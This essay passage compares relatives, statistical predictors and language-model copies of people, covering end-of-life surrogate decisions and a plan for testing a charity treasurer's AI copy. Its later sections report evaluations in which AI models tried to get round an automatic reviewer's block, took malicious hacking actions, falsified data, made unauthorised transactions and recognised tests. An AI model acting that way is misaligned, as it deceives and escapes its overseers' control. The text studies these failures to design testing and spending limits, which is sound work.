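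Carlsmith and Yudkowsky also differ over how much error is tolerable. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system with so many ways to pursue its goals that almost any flaw in its motives will eventually matter. Carlsmith mainly considers less capable systems whose options people can still restrict. An AI copy of a charity's treasurer could have quite peculiar motives without costing the charity much if it can pay only known suppliers, up to £500 at a time, but the same motives could be ruinous if it controls the whole bank account.

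## Copies that decide when the original cannot be asked

While the charity's treasurer is at work, anyone who doubts her copy's decision about a payment can ask her. Suppose she has a severe stroke and can no longer follow a conversation. Her doctors need to know whether to restart her heart if it stops. She never faced that choice while she was well, and she can't tell them now whether a guess about it is right. A good copy would be very useful to the doctors, but they would have no direct way to check it.

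Hospitals constantly face decisions about patients who cannot speak for themselves. Some patients have written an advance directive setting out the treatment they would want, but many people never write one, and no directive covers every situation. When no directive applies, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or other close relative, who is supposed to decide as the patient would have. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. The surrogate has the same job as an AI copy, and researchers have spent decades measuring how well surrogates do it.

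### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Researchers usually describe a hypothetical illness to someone who can still make decisions and ask what treatment they would want. They then separately ask that person's surrogate to predict the answer. In one scenario, a patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if the heart stops.

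*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve their accuracy. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), gives a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

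Relatives tend to be more confident than these figures justify. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over. More than 80 per cent thought they knew their partner's wishes for medical treatment rather well or very well, but 27 per cent were wrong about whether their partner wanted cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Still, the more confident people did better on average.

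Surrogates make these errors partly because they bring in their own preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside.

High agreement can also hide how little a surrogate knows about the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a study of 200 pairs who considered hypothetical strokes. In one scenario, the patient could have a drug that dissolves blood clots or no treatment, and surrogates predicted the choice correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted a yes just as often. Two unrelated sets of answers with that many yeses would agree 95.1 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures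 how much of the remaining room for agreement the surrogates filled:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18.$$

Five patients would have refused the drug, and their surrogates predicted this for one of them. In another scenario, 19 patients wanted a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug, and their surrogates predicted this for two.

### Preference predictors

If surrogates mostly know what people in general want, a computer might do as well with survey data. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a very simple rule based on American surveys. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. (Both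 figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a full patient preference predictor, which would also consider characteristics such as the patient's age, sex and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient, because it would be based on what similar people want.

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a design for a personalised predictor. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from or about the patient, such as interviews, questionnaires, health records and, with permission, private messages. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the many criticisms published since. They argue that such a system could prove more accurate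 than relatives, relieve some of the stress of making the decision, and help patients who have no suitable relative. In most cases, they want relatives and doctors to use its predictions as one source of information.

Researchers have only begun to test whether models can predict what patients would want. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey to predict whether each person would want CPR. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on data likely to be in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent accuracy. These were conventional machine-learning models, so the result doesn't show how well a language model would do.

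In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4, to predict which of two treatments a patient would choose. The treatments in each question differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost. Given a patient's answers to 28 questions, GPT-4 predicted the answers to another 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample answers to 64 per cent with ten, after which extra answers helped less. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the responses of real people who had had cancer. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same group says it remains unclear whether language models can predict individual choices when patients' preferences differ.

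The National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and an early prototype. The figure is the developers' own, and it means little unless we know how often a simple guess would have agreed with the participants.

The table makes that comparison for the other studies.

| Study | Choice | Who or what predicted it | Correct (%) | Simple guess (%) |
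|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | Life-saving treatment | Surrogates | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| Meier and colleagues | Forgoing life-prolonging treatment if recovery of capacity is unlikely | Partners | 81.3 | 94.6 |
| *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* | Clot-dissolving drug or nothing | Surrogates | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Starke and colleagues | CPR | Machine-learning model | up to 70.6 | about 63 |
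| Cheng and colleagues | One of two treatments | GPT-4 | 70.5 | 50 |

The simple guess is the survey-based rule in the first row, the majority's answer in the next three and a coin toss in the last. The 63 per cent for Starke and colleagues' model is approximate because it comes from Meier and colleagues' smaller sample in the same survey programme. The coin toss is a weak baseline, since always choosing the longer expected survival might do better. Meier and colleagues also let partners say they had no idea, and those who gave an answer were right 91 per cent of the time, which is still below 94.6 per cent.

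*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. This is overstated if chance means a coin toss, but in the first three rows the surrogates did no better than a guess that ignored the individual. Always guessing the majority's answer, though, is wrong for every patient who wants something unusual. A personalised copy would be most valuable for those patients, but its average accuracy doesn't show whether it can identify them.

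### Objections to a personal predictor

Earp and colleagues answer several doubts about accuracy by saying that researchers should build the system and find out. They are right that argument alone can't settle this, but some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a figure of about 85 per cent from the first version of Park and colleagues' study of interview-based copies. That figure is the copies' accuracy divided by how consistently participants repeated their own answers on a retest, which makes even a method that ignores the individual look accurate. The questions were also about general attitudes and circumstances, so good results there may not carry over to medical choices.

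Georg Starke and Ralf Jox raised the concern that a fine-tuned model might fall back on views common in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that different fine-tuning choices could fix. Perhaps so, but copies built by other methods have already drifted towards their base models, and a patient who holds a minority view about dying has the most to lose from it. (Starke and Jox, despite their doubts, went on to help build the Swiss predictor.)

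Another objection, made in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that producing text like a patient's earlier messages is a different task from predicting her medical choices. The two can coincide if her messages include something relevant, such as remarks about risk or about how her religion bears on treatment. Earp and colleagues give an example in which a predictor cites an e-mail from 1990. After a friend's father lost the ability to communicate, the patient had written that he would never want to be kept alive like that. This is excellent evidence, but a relative could also find it by searching the patient's e-mails. A language model would add more if it could combine many weaker clues into a good prediction, but nobody has yet shown this for real patients.

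Some critics think that even a correct prediction isn't enough, because respecting a patient means understanding her reasons, which requires having known her. Earp and colleagues answer that it is still useful to know whether a patient would want treatment, even if nobody can say exactly why. That seems fair for situations the patient clearly had in mind, but in a new situation the reason matters for prediction as well as for respect. Someone may have refused a ventilator because she feared pain or because she didn't want to burden her family, and these reasons lead to different choices about a painless treatment that lasts for years.

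Other critics worry about the source material, since people often post a flattering version of their lives on social media. Earp and colleagues point out that people also present themselves favourably in formal end-of-life planning, for instance by stressing family and religion. They would let patients choose which material to include. Better material would help, but the patient might still have been wrong about what she would want.

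### The missing answer

All of these tests compare predictions with answers from people who can still give them, but the treasurer's doctors need to know what she would choose in the illness she actually has. Earp and colleagues explain that nobody can observe this choice, because she may never have recorded a view and can't confirm a prediction now. She may die before she can, and even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she would choose.

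One proposal is to study people who are close to losing the capacity to decide. Researchers would ask for their preferences shortly before they lose it and compare the answers with predictions made from earlier material. If patients recover, researchers could ask them again. This would be a much better test than asking healthy people to imagine being in a coma, although it still wouldn't reveal what a particular patient would have said while she was unable to speak.

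*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim, who found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable over time and through changes in health. But about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose a predictor matches a person's recorded answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $a$, and that the person would later reverse that answer with probability $c$. If the reversals have nothing to do with the predictor's errors, it matches the later choice with probability

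$$a(1-c) + (1-a)c = c + a(1-2c).$$

With $c = 0.3$, a perfect copy of the recorded answers is right 70 per cent of the time. A predictor that was 70.6 per cent accurate on the recorded answers falls to 58 per cent, and a relative who was 68 per cent accurate falls to 57. In general, a lead of ten percentage points shrinks to four. The true $c$ for any one question could be much lower, because the 30 per cent is the share of patients who changed answers, not the share of answers that changed.

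The formula also assumes that neither predictor notices the change. A husband who has nursed his wife for two years may know that she no longer dreads dependence, while a copy built from her old e-mails has no information about this. But Earp and colleagues point out that a copy could include last month's messages, which a relative who has lost touch would not have seen.

People may also be wrong about themselves from the start. Herington and Kluger, two critics whom Earp and colleagues answer, argue that patients often predict their own future preferences poorly. Saying "no ventilator" in a survey has no consequences, and Park and colleagues suspected that interviews capture the values people express better than what they do when something is at stake. If the treasurer wrongly believes that she would refuse a ventilator, a perfect copy of her statements will repeat the mistake.

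### Which version of the person to match

*Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) asks which version of a person a copy should reflect, since people change and a trained language model doesn't. Suppose that at 55 the treasurer wrote that she would rather die than depend on others. At 70, after a mild stroke, she needs help getting dressed but tells her sister that life is still good. A second stroke leaves her unable to decide anything, and then she develops pneumonia.

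A copy that matches the document would refuse antibiotics, but one that matches the treasurer as she was when she spoke to her sister might accept them. One could also try to build a copy of her as she would be after careful reflection, perhaps after meeting people who live well with severe disabilities.

The document is the easiest version to test against, because it contains her actual words. But it describes a life she hadn't yet experienced, and she seems to have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues aim for the values the patient held when she was last able to decide, which here favours what she told her sister. This comes closest to the standard of substituted judgment, but it still requires a guess, because needing help with a zip is very different from needing help with everything.

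The reflective version is attractive because people sometimes regret decisions they make in fear or ignorance. But somebody has to decide what counts as good reflection. A developer who thinks sensible people accept treatment could build a copy that always ends up choosing treatment, and no answer from the patient could expose the bias. So it seems safer to use this version only if she asked for it.

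She could settle part of the question while she is well by saying whether later remarks should override the document. Two other respondents to Earp and colleagues, Ballantyne and Style, suggest using a predictor to draft an advance directive that the person then corrects. This is probably the best use of a copy in this field because the original can still object, but it can't help with situations the draft leaves out.

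Some relatives don't want to base the decision on a prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of preference predictors. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose using AI predictions to improve best-interest decisions as well. A prediction would then be one of several facts about the patient's welfare, and an error in it might matter less.

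### Copies of the dead

Once the original has died, there is no longer even a small chance that they will recover and object. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes how Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from her saved online conversations with her best friend, who had died in a traffic accident. She was so impressed that she founded the company behind the chatbot app Replika. Kuyda could judge whether the chatbot sounded like her friend, but she couldn't ask whether her friend would have agreed with anything new it said.

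Anna Strasser and others built a copy of Daniel Dennett with his consent and featured it at a conference in Berlin while he was alive. They had agreed with him that no third parties would have access to it and that they would delete it when he died. He died shortly after the conference, and they deleted it. The arrangement was sensible because a philosopher's readers might otherwise have taken new sentences from the copy as his considered views.

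Annoni and colleagues discuss proposals to let copies give evidence on behalf of the dead, and object that courts rely on accountable witnesses who can face cross-examination. A lawyer could question a copy, but its answers would all be predictions from the material it was built from. If the copy were wrong about what the dead person saw, consistent answers would make the error more convincing.

They also object to calling these systems "digital twins". The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a model of a physical system, such as an aircraft, that receives a continuous stream of data from it. For a copy of a person, Annoni and colleagues consider three things the word might mean:

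- **Similar output.** People who know the original can't reliably tell the copy's answers from the original's.
- **Similar information and unity.** The copy also has access to the information that shaped the person and acts as one coherent agent at work, at home and elsewhere.
- **Similar experience.** The copy also has conscious experiences like the person's.

They argue that current systems fail on all three counts. Their evidence for the first is thin. It relies on the experiment with Dennett's copy, an early system built on GPT-3. They say both experts and blog readers could reliably identify the real Dennett, while Karpus and Strasser say the same experiment showed that even experts found this difficult. The experts were right about half the time, compared with a fifth for guessing, so either description is defensible, though "reliably" is too strong.

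Their case against the word "twin" doesn't depend much on that experiment. An engineer can correct an engine's twin using new readings from the engine. When a patient loses capacity or dies, the new readings stop, so a copy is least like an engineering twin when people most want to consult it. The name can also do practical harm. Annoni and colleagues fear that relatives may defer to a copy that sounds like the patient, even when they know something relevant that it lacks. They mention "role-playing system" as a possible alternative, which at least makes clear that the patient isn't the one speaking.

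### Choosing between a copy and a relative

Some critics want certainty that a prediction matches the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues rightly reply that no relative can offer that certainty, and perhaps not even the patient can. The treasurer's doctors have to compare the copy with her sister, who may be exhausted and frightened, and may misjudge the treasurer's wishes about a third of the time.

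The evidence on accuracy does not clearly favor either the treasurer's copy or her sister. Starke and colleagues' predictor answered the same question more accurately than partners did, but it wasn't a language model. GPT-4 reached a similar percentage, but with synthetic patients and easier comparisons. Neither result shows that a language-model copy of the treasurer would predict her wishes better than her sister would.

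The sister can also do things that a yes-or-no test doesn't measure. She can ask the doctors what "unlikely to recover" means, notice that the treasurer relaxes when she hears music, or request another week before deciding. She can explain her decision to the rest of the family and take responsibility for it. But she may want her sister kept alive in almost any circumstances, and Batteux and colleagues' work suggests she won't be able to set that wish aside completely.

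A relative and an AI copy are likely to make different kinds of mistakes when predicting what a patient would want. A relative's prediction tends to shift towards the relative's own wishes, while a copy's may shift towards the average person or the base model. If the predictions differ, the doctors have a reason to recheck the evidence, such as the e-mail behind the copy's prediction. Agreement is more reassuring than either prediction alone, but both could rest on the same outdated remark.

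How accurate a copy needs to be depends on what it is allowed to do. Earp and colleagues originally thought a predictor would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues reasonably argue that if hospitals also use it to challenge relatives or settle disputes between them, it should clearly outperform the relatives. The surrogates in the 2022 interviews wanted to decide for themselves how to use a predictor, and some feared that hospitals might use one to deny expensive care.

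When a patient has no family or close friends, doctors who have never met her have to guess what she would want. Several studies found that doctors predict patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates do. Even a copy only as accurate as a typical relative could therefore be an improvement for her, provided she had left enough material to build it.

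## How to test a copy for new, high-stakes situations

Before relying on the copy of its treasurer, the charity should ask her, while she is well, about payments that have never come up. Her time is limited, so the charity needs to make good use of each answer.

### Leaving out whole kinds of payment

The charity could hold back every grant instead of a random set of decisions, build a copy from the remaining records, and see how that copy handles the grants. It could then do the same for equipment, travel and so on, building a new copy each time. The results would show how well copies built this way handle a kind of payment they have no examples of.

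These results rest on fewer observations than they seem to. Suppose the records contain ten kinds of payment, with 500 of each, and the copies do well on all ten. For predicting how the copies will handle new kinds, that counts as ten successes rather than 5,000. The calculation behind the rule of three gives $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$, so at 95% confidence the copies could still fail on about a quarter of new kinds. This assumes that the new kinds are drawn at random from the same range as the old ones, which frauds are not.

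*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses Twin-2K-500, whose 88 held-out questions cover 17 tasks. But it claims only that its twins transfer to new people and new products within a pricing task, not that they transfer to other subjects or question formats.

Each kind of situation also needs its own score, because an overall average would hide differences between them. Gulaya's documents about how a writer reasons helped most with questions that required interpretation, but could make answers worse on questions that only required recalling a fact.

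### Looking for disagreement

The charity could build five copies from the same records, using different base models or different parts of the material, and give them all 60,000 invented payments. This takes none of the treasurer's time. She then rules only on the payments the copies disagree about.

Disagreement among models can be a good guide to where they go wrong. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed strongly, they broke their developers' written rules 5 to 13 times as often. But those models came from different families. Copies built from one set of records are more likely to share a mistake, which comparing them would not reveal.

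If each of the five copies independently has an 80 per cent chance of learning the signature rule, all five will learn it with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. They will then all pay the crooked director, and the search will find nothing. The probability that all five learn the rule is higher if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The treasurer should therefore also see some payments that every copy approved, especially large or unusual ones.

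This search finds atypical payments, so the copy's error rate on them doesn't predict its error rate at work. If the developers train the copy on the treasurer's answers, they need new cases for the next test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable widely released model, includes tests that OpenAI built after training had finished. In one, an automatic reviewer has just blocked something the model tried to do. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that passing such a test doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

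### Changing one feature at a time

When a copy gets a payment wrong, the mistake alone may not reveal which rule the copy follows. Testers can find out more by starting from a routine payment that the copy approves and changing one detail of it. The table shows the decision each of three possible rules would produce.

| Change to a routine payment | What the board would endorse | The right signature | A familiar supplier |
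|---|---|---|---|
| New invoice number | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Signature missing | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Board minutes rule out the purchase | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| New supplier that the board has agreed to | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

Any two of the last three changes are enough to tell these rules apart. Changing the invoice number is a control. If the copy refuses after that change, it may be reacting to anything unfamiliar, and its other refusals are weaker evidence of which rule it follows.

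The treasurer should answer the same cases, because she may not follow any of these rules exactly. She might hold an unsigned payment until she has called the director, even though the board would endorse the payment.

The UK AI Security Institute used a similar comparison on Astra, in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra seems to have respected a stated boundary much more reliably than one it had to infer, but it often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, which may have affected its choices.

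The equivalent test for the treasurer's copy is to send it the same £40,000 invoice twice. In one version, the covering e-mail mentions that the director owns the consultancy. In the other, this fact appears only in a company register among the copy's files. If the copy refuses the first invoice and pays the second, it can act on a conflict of interest when told about it but doesn't check for one itself.

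Detecting rare failures takes many repetitions. In another test, by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Only 500 runs of each version would have had a 43 per cent chance of showing no falsification at all. But repeating a test can't reveal the effect of a feature of the situation that nobody has thought to change.

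### Pressure, real stakes and the passage of time

Park and colleagues' copies predicted survey answers much better than choices involving money. No charity will risk £40,000 to see what its treasurer does, but it can get closer to that situation than a survey would by using her real work. For some months, she and the copy both decide every payment without seeing each other's answers, and only her decisions take effect. If she agrees in advance, the board can also give both of them the same fake invoices, some with a short deadline and a plea from a director to pay quickly.

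OpenAI put its models under pressure by giving them extremely hard hacking problems and planting an easier, forbidden way to get an answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the forbidden route in 55.4 per cent of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3 per cent of the time. But the treasurer may fear for her job, which is a different kind of pressure from words in a model's instructions.

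Language models may behave differently when they detect a test. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest.

Replaying real work can make a test more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from there. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The charity could do the same with the e-mails that led up to past payment decisions, though a replay can include only situations that have already happened.

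Good test results can go out of date, because the treasurer may become stricter after a fraud at another charity, or the developer may update the model behind the copy. Every few months, the charity should give both of them some old cases along with new ones. Comparing their answers to the old cases with their earlier answers will show which of them has changed.

Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that long-running surveys record how the same people's opinions and lives change. Researchers could build copies from people's early answers to these surveys and measure how quickly the copies go out of date.

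### Three approaches to the worst case

All these tests can miss a rare disaster. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano named three ways to deal with this: find the situations where a system is likely to behave badly, prove that no such situations exist, or understand how the system works well enough to see why it won't behave badly. He had discussed them in an essay on worst-case performance.

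The usual way to find bad situations is adversarial training. A person or another AI system searches for inputs that make the system fail, and the developers train on those failures, then repeat the process. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used this method to train a classifier to filter out text in which somebody gets injured. People searched for injuries it missed, some of them using a tool made for the purpose. Christiano worries that such a search always ends too early. If each failure takes twice as long to find as the last, testers will soon stop finding any, but the system will be used for far longer and in more varied situations, where the next failure can still occur.

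Verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. The proof requires an exact definition of "bad" and has to be feasible for a very large model. A rule like "never pay more than £500" is easy to define, but "never pay what the treasurer would refuse" is defined only by her judgment. Christiano suggested defining bad behaviour with a slow but trusted model of the person and checking a faster system against it, but the charity doesn't have a trusted model of the treasurer.

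His third approach is interpretability, the study of how a model produces its behaviour. He imagines aliens who have people solve mathematics problems. The aliens might conclude from tests that people always solve the problems faithfully, but if they could look inside people's heads, they might discover that people do it only because they expect to die otherwise.

Christiano is most hopeful about using interpretability to detect deliberate harm, because the intelligence needed to plan it must have done something during training. The signature rule isn't deliberate harm, but the copy would apply it to every routine payment, so a researcher might find it there using the same methods. A gap in the copy's knowledge of consultancies would be much harder to find this way.

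### Evidence from inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Some directions in the space of possible activations go with personality traits. Chen and colleagues called these directions persona vectors in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

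1. Write one instruction that brings out a trait, such as agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Use a second model to discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
4. Average the activations for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}.$$

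Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations as it writes makes it show more of the trait. Researchers can also measure how far the activations already point along $v$ without adding anything.

These measurements have some predictive power. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a measurement taken just before the model replies predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) says persona vectors also predicted the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning.

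The accuracy depends on the trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compared the level of a trait that a model's instructions called for with the measurement along that trait's vector. A straight line accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation for five traits, including empathy and formality, but only 34 per cent for the tendency to make things up.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models lose their usual character. They had three open models play 275 roles, then subtracted the average activations for those roles from the average for the model's normal assistant character to get a direction. The models stayed close to the assistant end of this direction while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users worked through emotional problems or wanted to discuss the model's own nature. Models that were further from the assistant end in one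 reply tended to respond more harmfully to the next request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

The charity could use the same method if it had access to its copy's activations. It would contrast them with the plain model's activations on the same invoices, then watch whether the copy drifted towards the plain model during a long day's work. If so, the charity could restart the copy with a fresh prompt.

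A model's distance from the assistant reveals that it has left its usual character, but not the new character's goal. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were a similar distance from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers.

It is also unclear what any one direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different directions can change a model's behaviour in the same way. Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that the model lacks one. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, looked for directions for 53 traits in two models. One model refused to write the evil answers that the usual method requires, so they found no direction for evil. But a direction taken from a fine-tuned version of that model also worked on the model before fine-tuning.

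Traits also don't distinguish between the treasurer's possible rules, because a copy following either rule could be cautious and polite. A researcher could use cases where the board's endorsement and the right signature conflict to look for a direction that separates payments the board would endorse from payments with the right signature. Finding one would show that the copy represents the difference, but not that it uses that difference to decide.

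Internal measures have also performed poorly on a simpler problem. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a symbol to its answer when it classified a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of internal measures that had no information about the symbol's meaning, and none reliably predicted when it would appear.

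### A test plan for the treasurer's copy

Suppose the charity wants the copy to handle 2,000 payments a year, each of up to £500, to suppliers it already uses. The charity would accept an expected loss of £2,000 a year from payments the treasurer would have refused. That is four bad payments at £500 each, so the test should check whether the copy wrongly approves at most one in 500 of these small payments.

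For nine months, the treasurer and the copy separately decide all such payments, about 1,500. When their decisions differ, she reviews the payment again without seeing which answer was hers, because she makes mistakes too. To pass, the copy must make no wrongful approvals, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such errors below 0.2 per cent. It must also approve at least 95 per cent of the payments she approves, so that a copy can't pass by refusing everything.

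The charity also prepares 200 deliberately difficult cases. They include the one-feature changes, payments that several copies disagreed about, fake invoices that come with pressure to pay, and a kind of payment that isn't in the records. The treasurer rules on all of them. The copy must not approve any fraud that she could recognise from the files. If it does, the charity stops using it for that kind of payment. Retraining the copy on that case and repeating the test would only show that it had learned the answer.

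The copy needs baselines on both sets of cases, like those Di Cursi and colleagues used. These can be the signature rule, the plain language model, and a copy of another treasurer. The signature rule may well also get a perfect score on the 1,500 ordinary payments, so passing that part supports the claim about small payments but no claim about goals. On the 200 difficult cases, the copy should clearly beat all three baselines.

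Some decisions stay with the treasurer whatever the score:

- payments over £500;
- first payments to a new supplier, and changes to a supplier's bank details;
- payments from which a director or a director's family could gain;
- payments on which a second copy disagrees, much as the imitator that asks for help would hand them over;
- changes to the copy's own limits.

If the treasurer can no longer answer test questions, nobody can check the copy's answers against hers again. Her successor should then take over these decisions, and the copy should stop approving payments when its next test is due.

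### How limits on authority make testing easier

Let the copy handle $N$ payments a year of at most $C$ pounds each, and let $L$ be the expected yearly loss that the charity will accept. The rate of wrongful approvals has to be below $L/(NC)$, so the number of clean tests required is about

$$n \approx \frac{3NC}{L}.$$

If a copy makes 2,000 payments a year and the acceptable loss over that year is £2,000, a limit of £500 per payment requires 1,500 tests without a failure. A limit of £40,000 would require 120,000, which is 60 years' worth of payments. Ziegler and colleagues distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. Limiting each payment brings the copy closer to a low-stakes setting, where ordinary sampling is much more useful.

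The formula still assumes that next year's payments will resemble the tested ones, but a fraudster could split £40,000 into 80 invoices of £500. A cap on total spending doesn't depend on that assumption. If the copy can spend at most £5,000 a week, and the treasurer reviews each week's payments before releasing the next week's money, the charity can lose no more than £5,000 before she has a chance to step in, even if every decision the copy makes is wrong.

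The bank should enforce these limits, because a model may not follow them reliably. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, the rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8 per cent for Astra. Instructions about when to get the user's approval reduced these rates to 7.4 and 4.3 per cent. A bank that rejects every transfer over £500 will stop the £40,000 payment even if the copy ignores its instructions.
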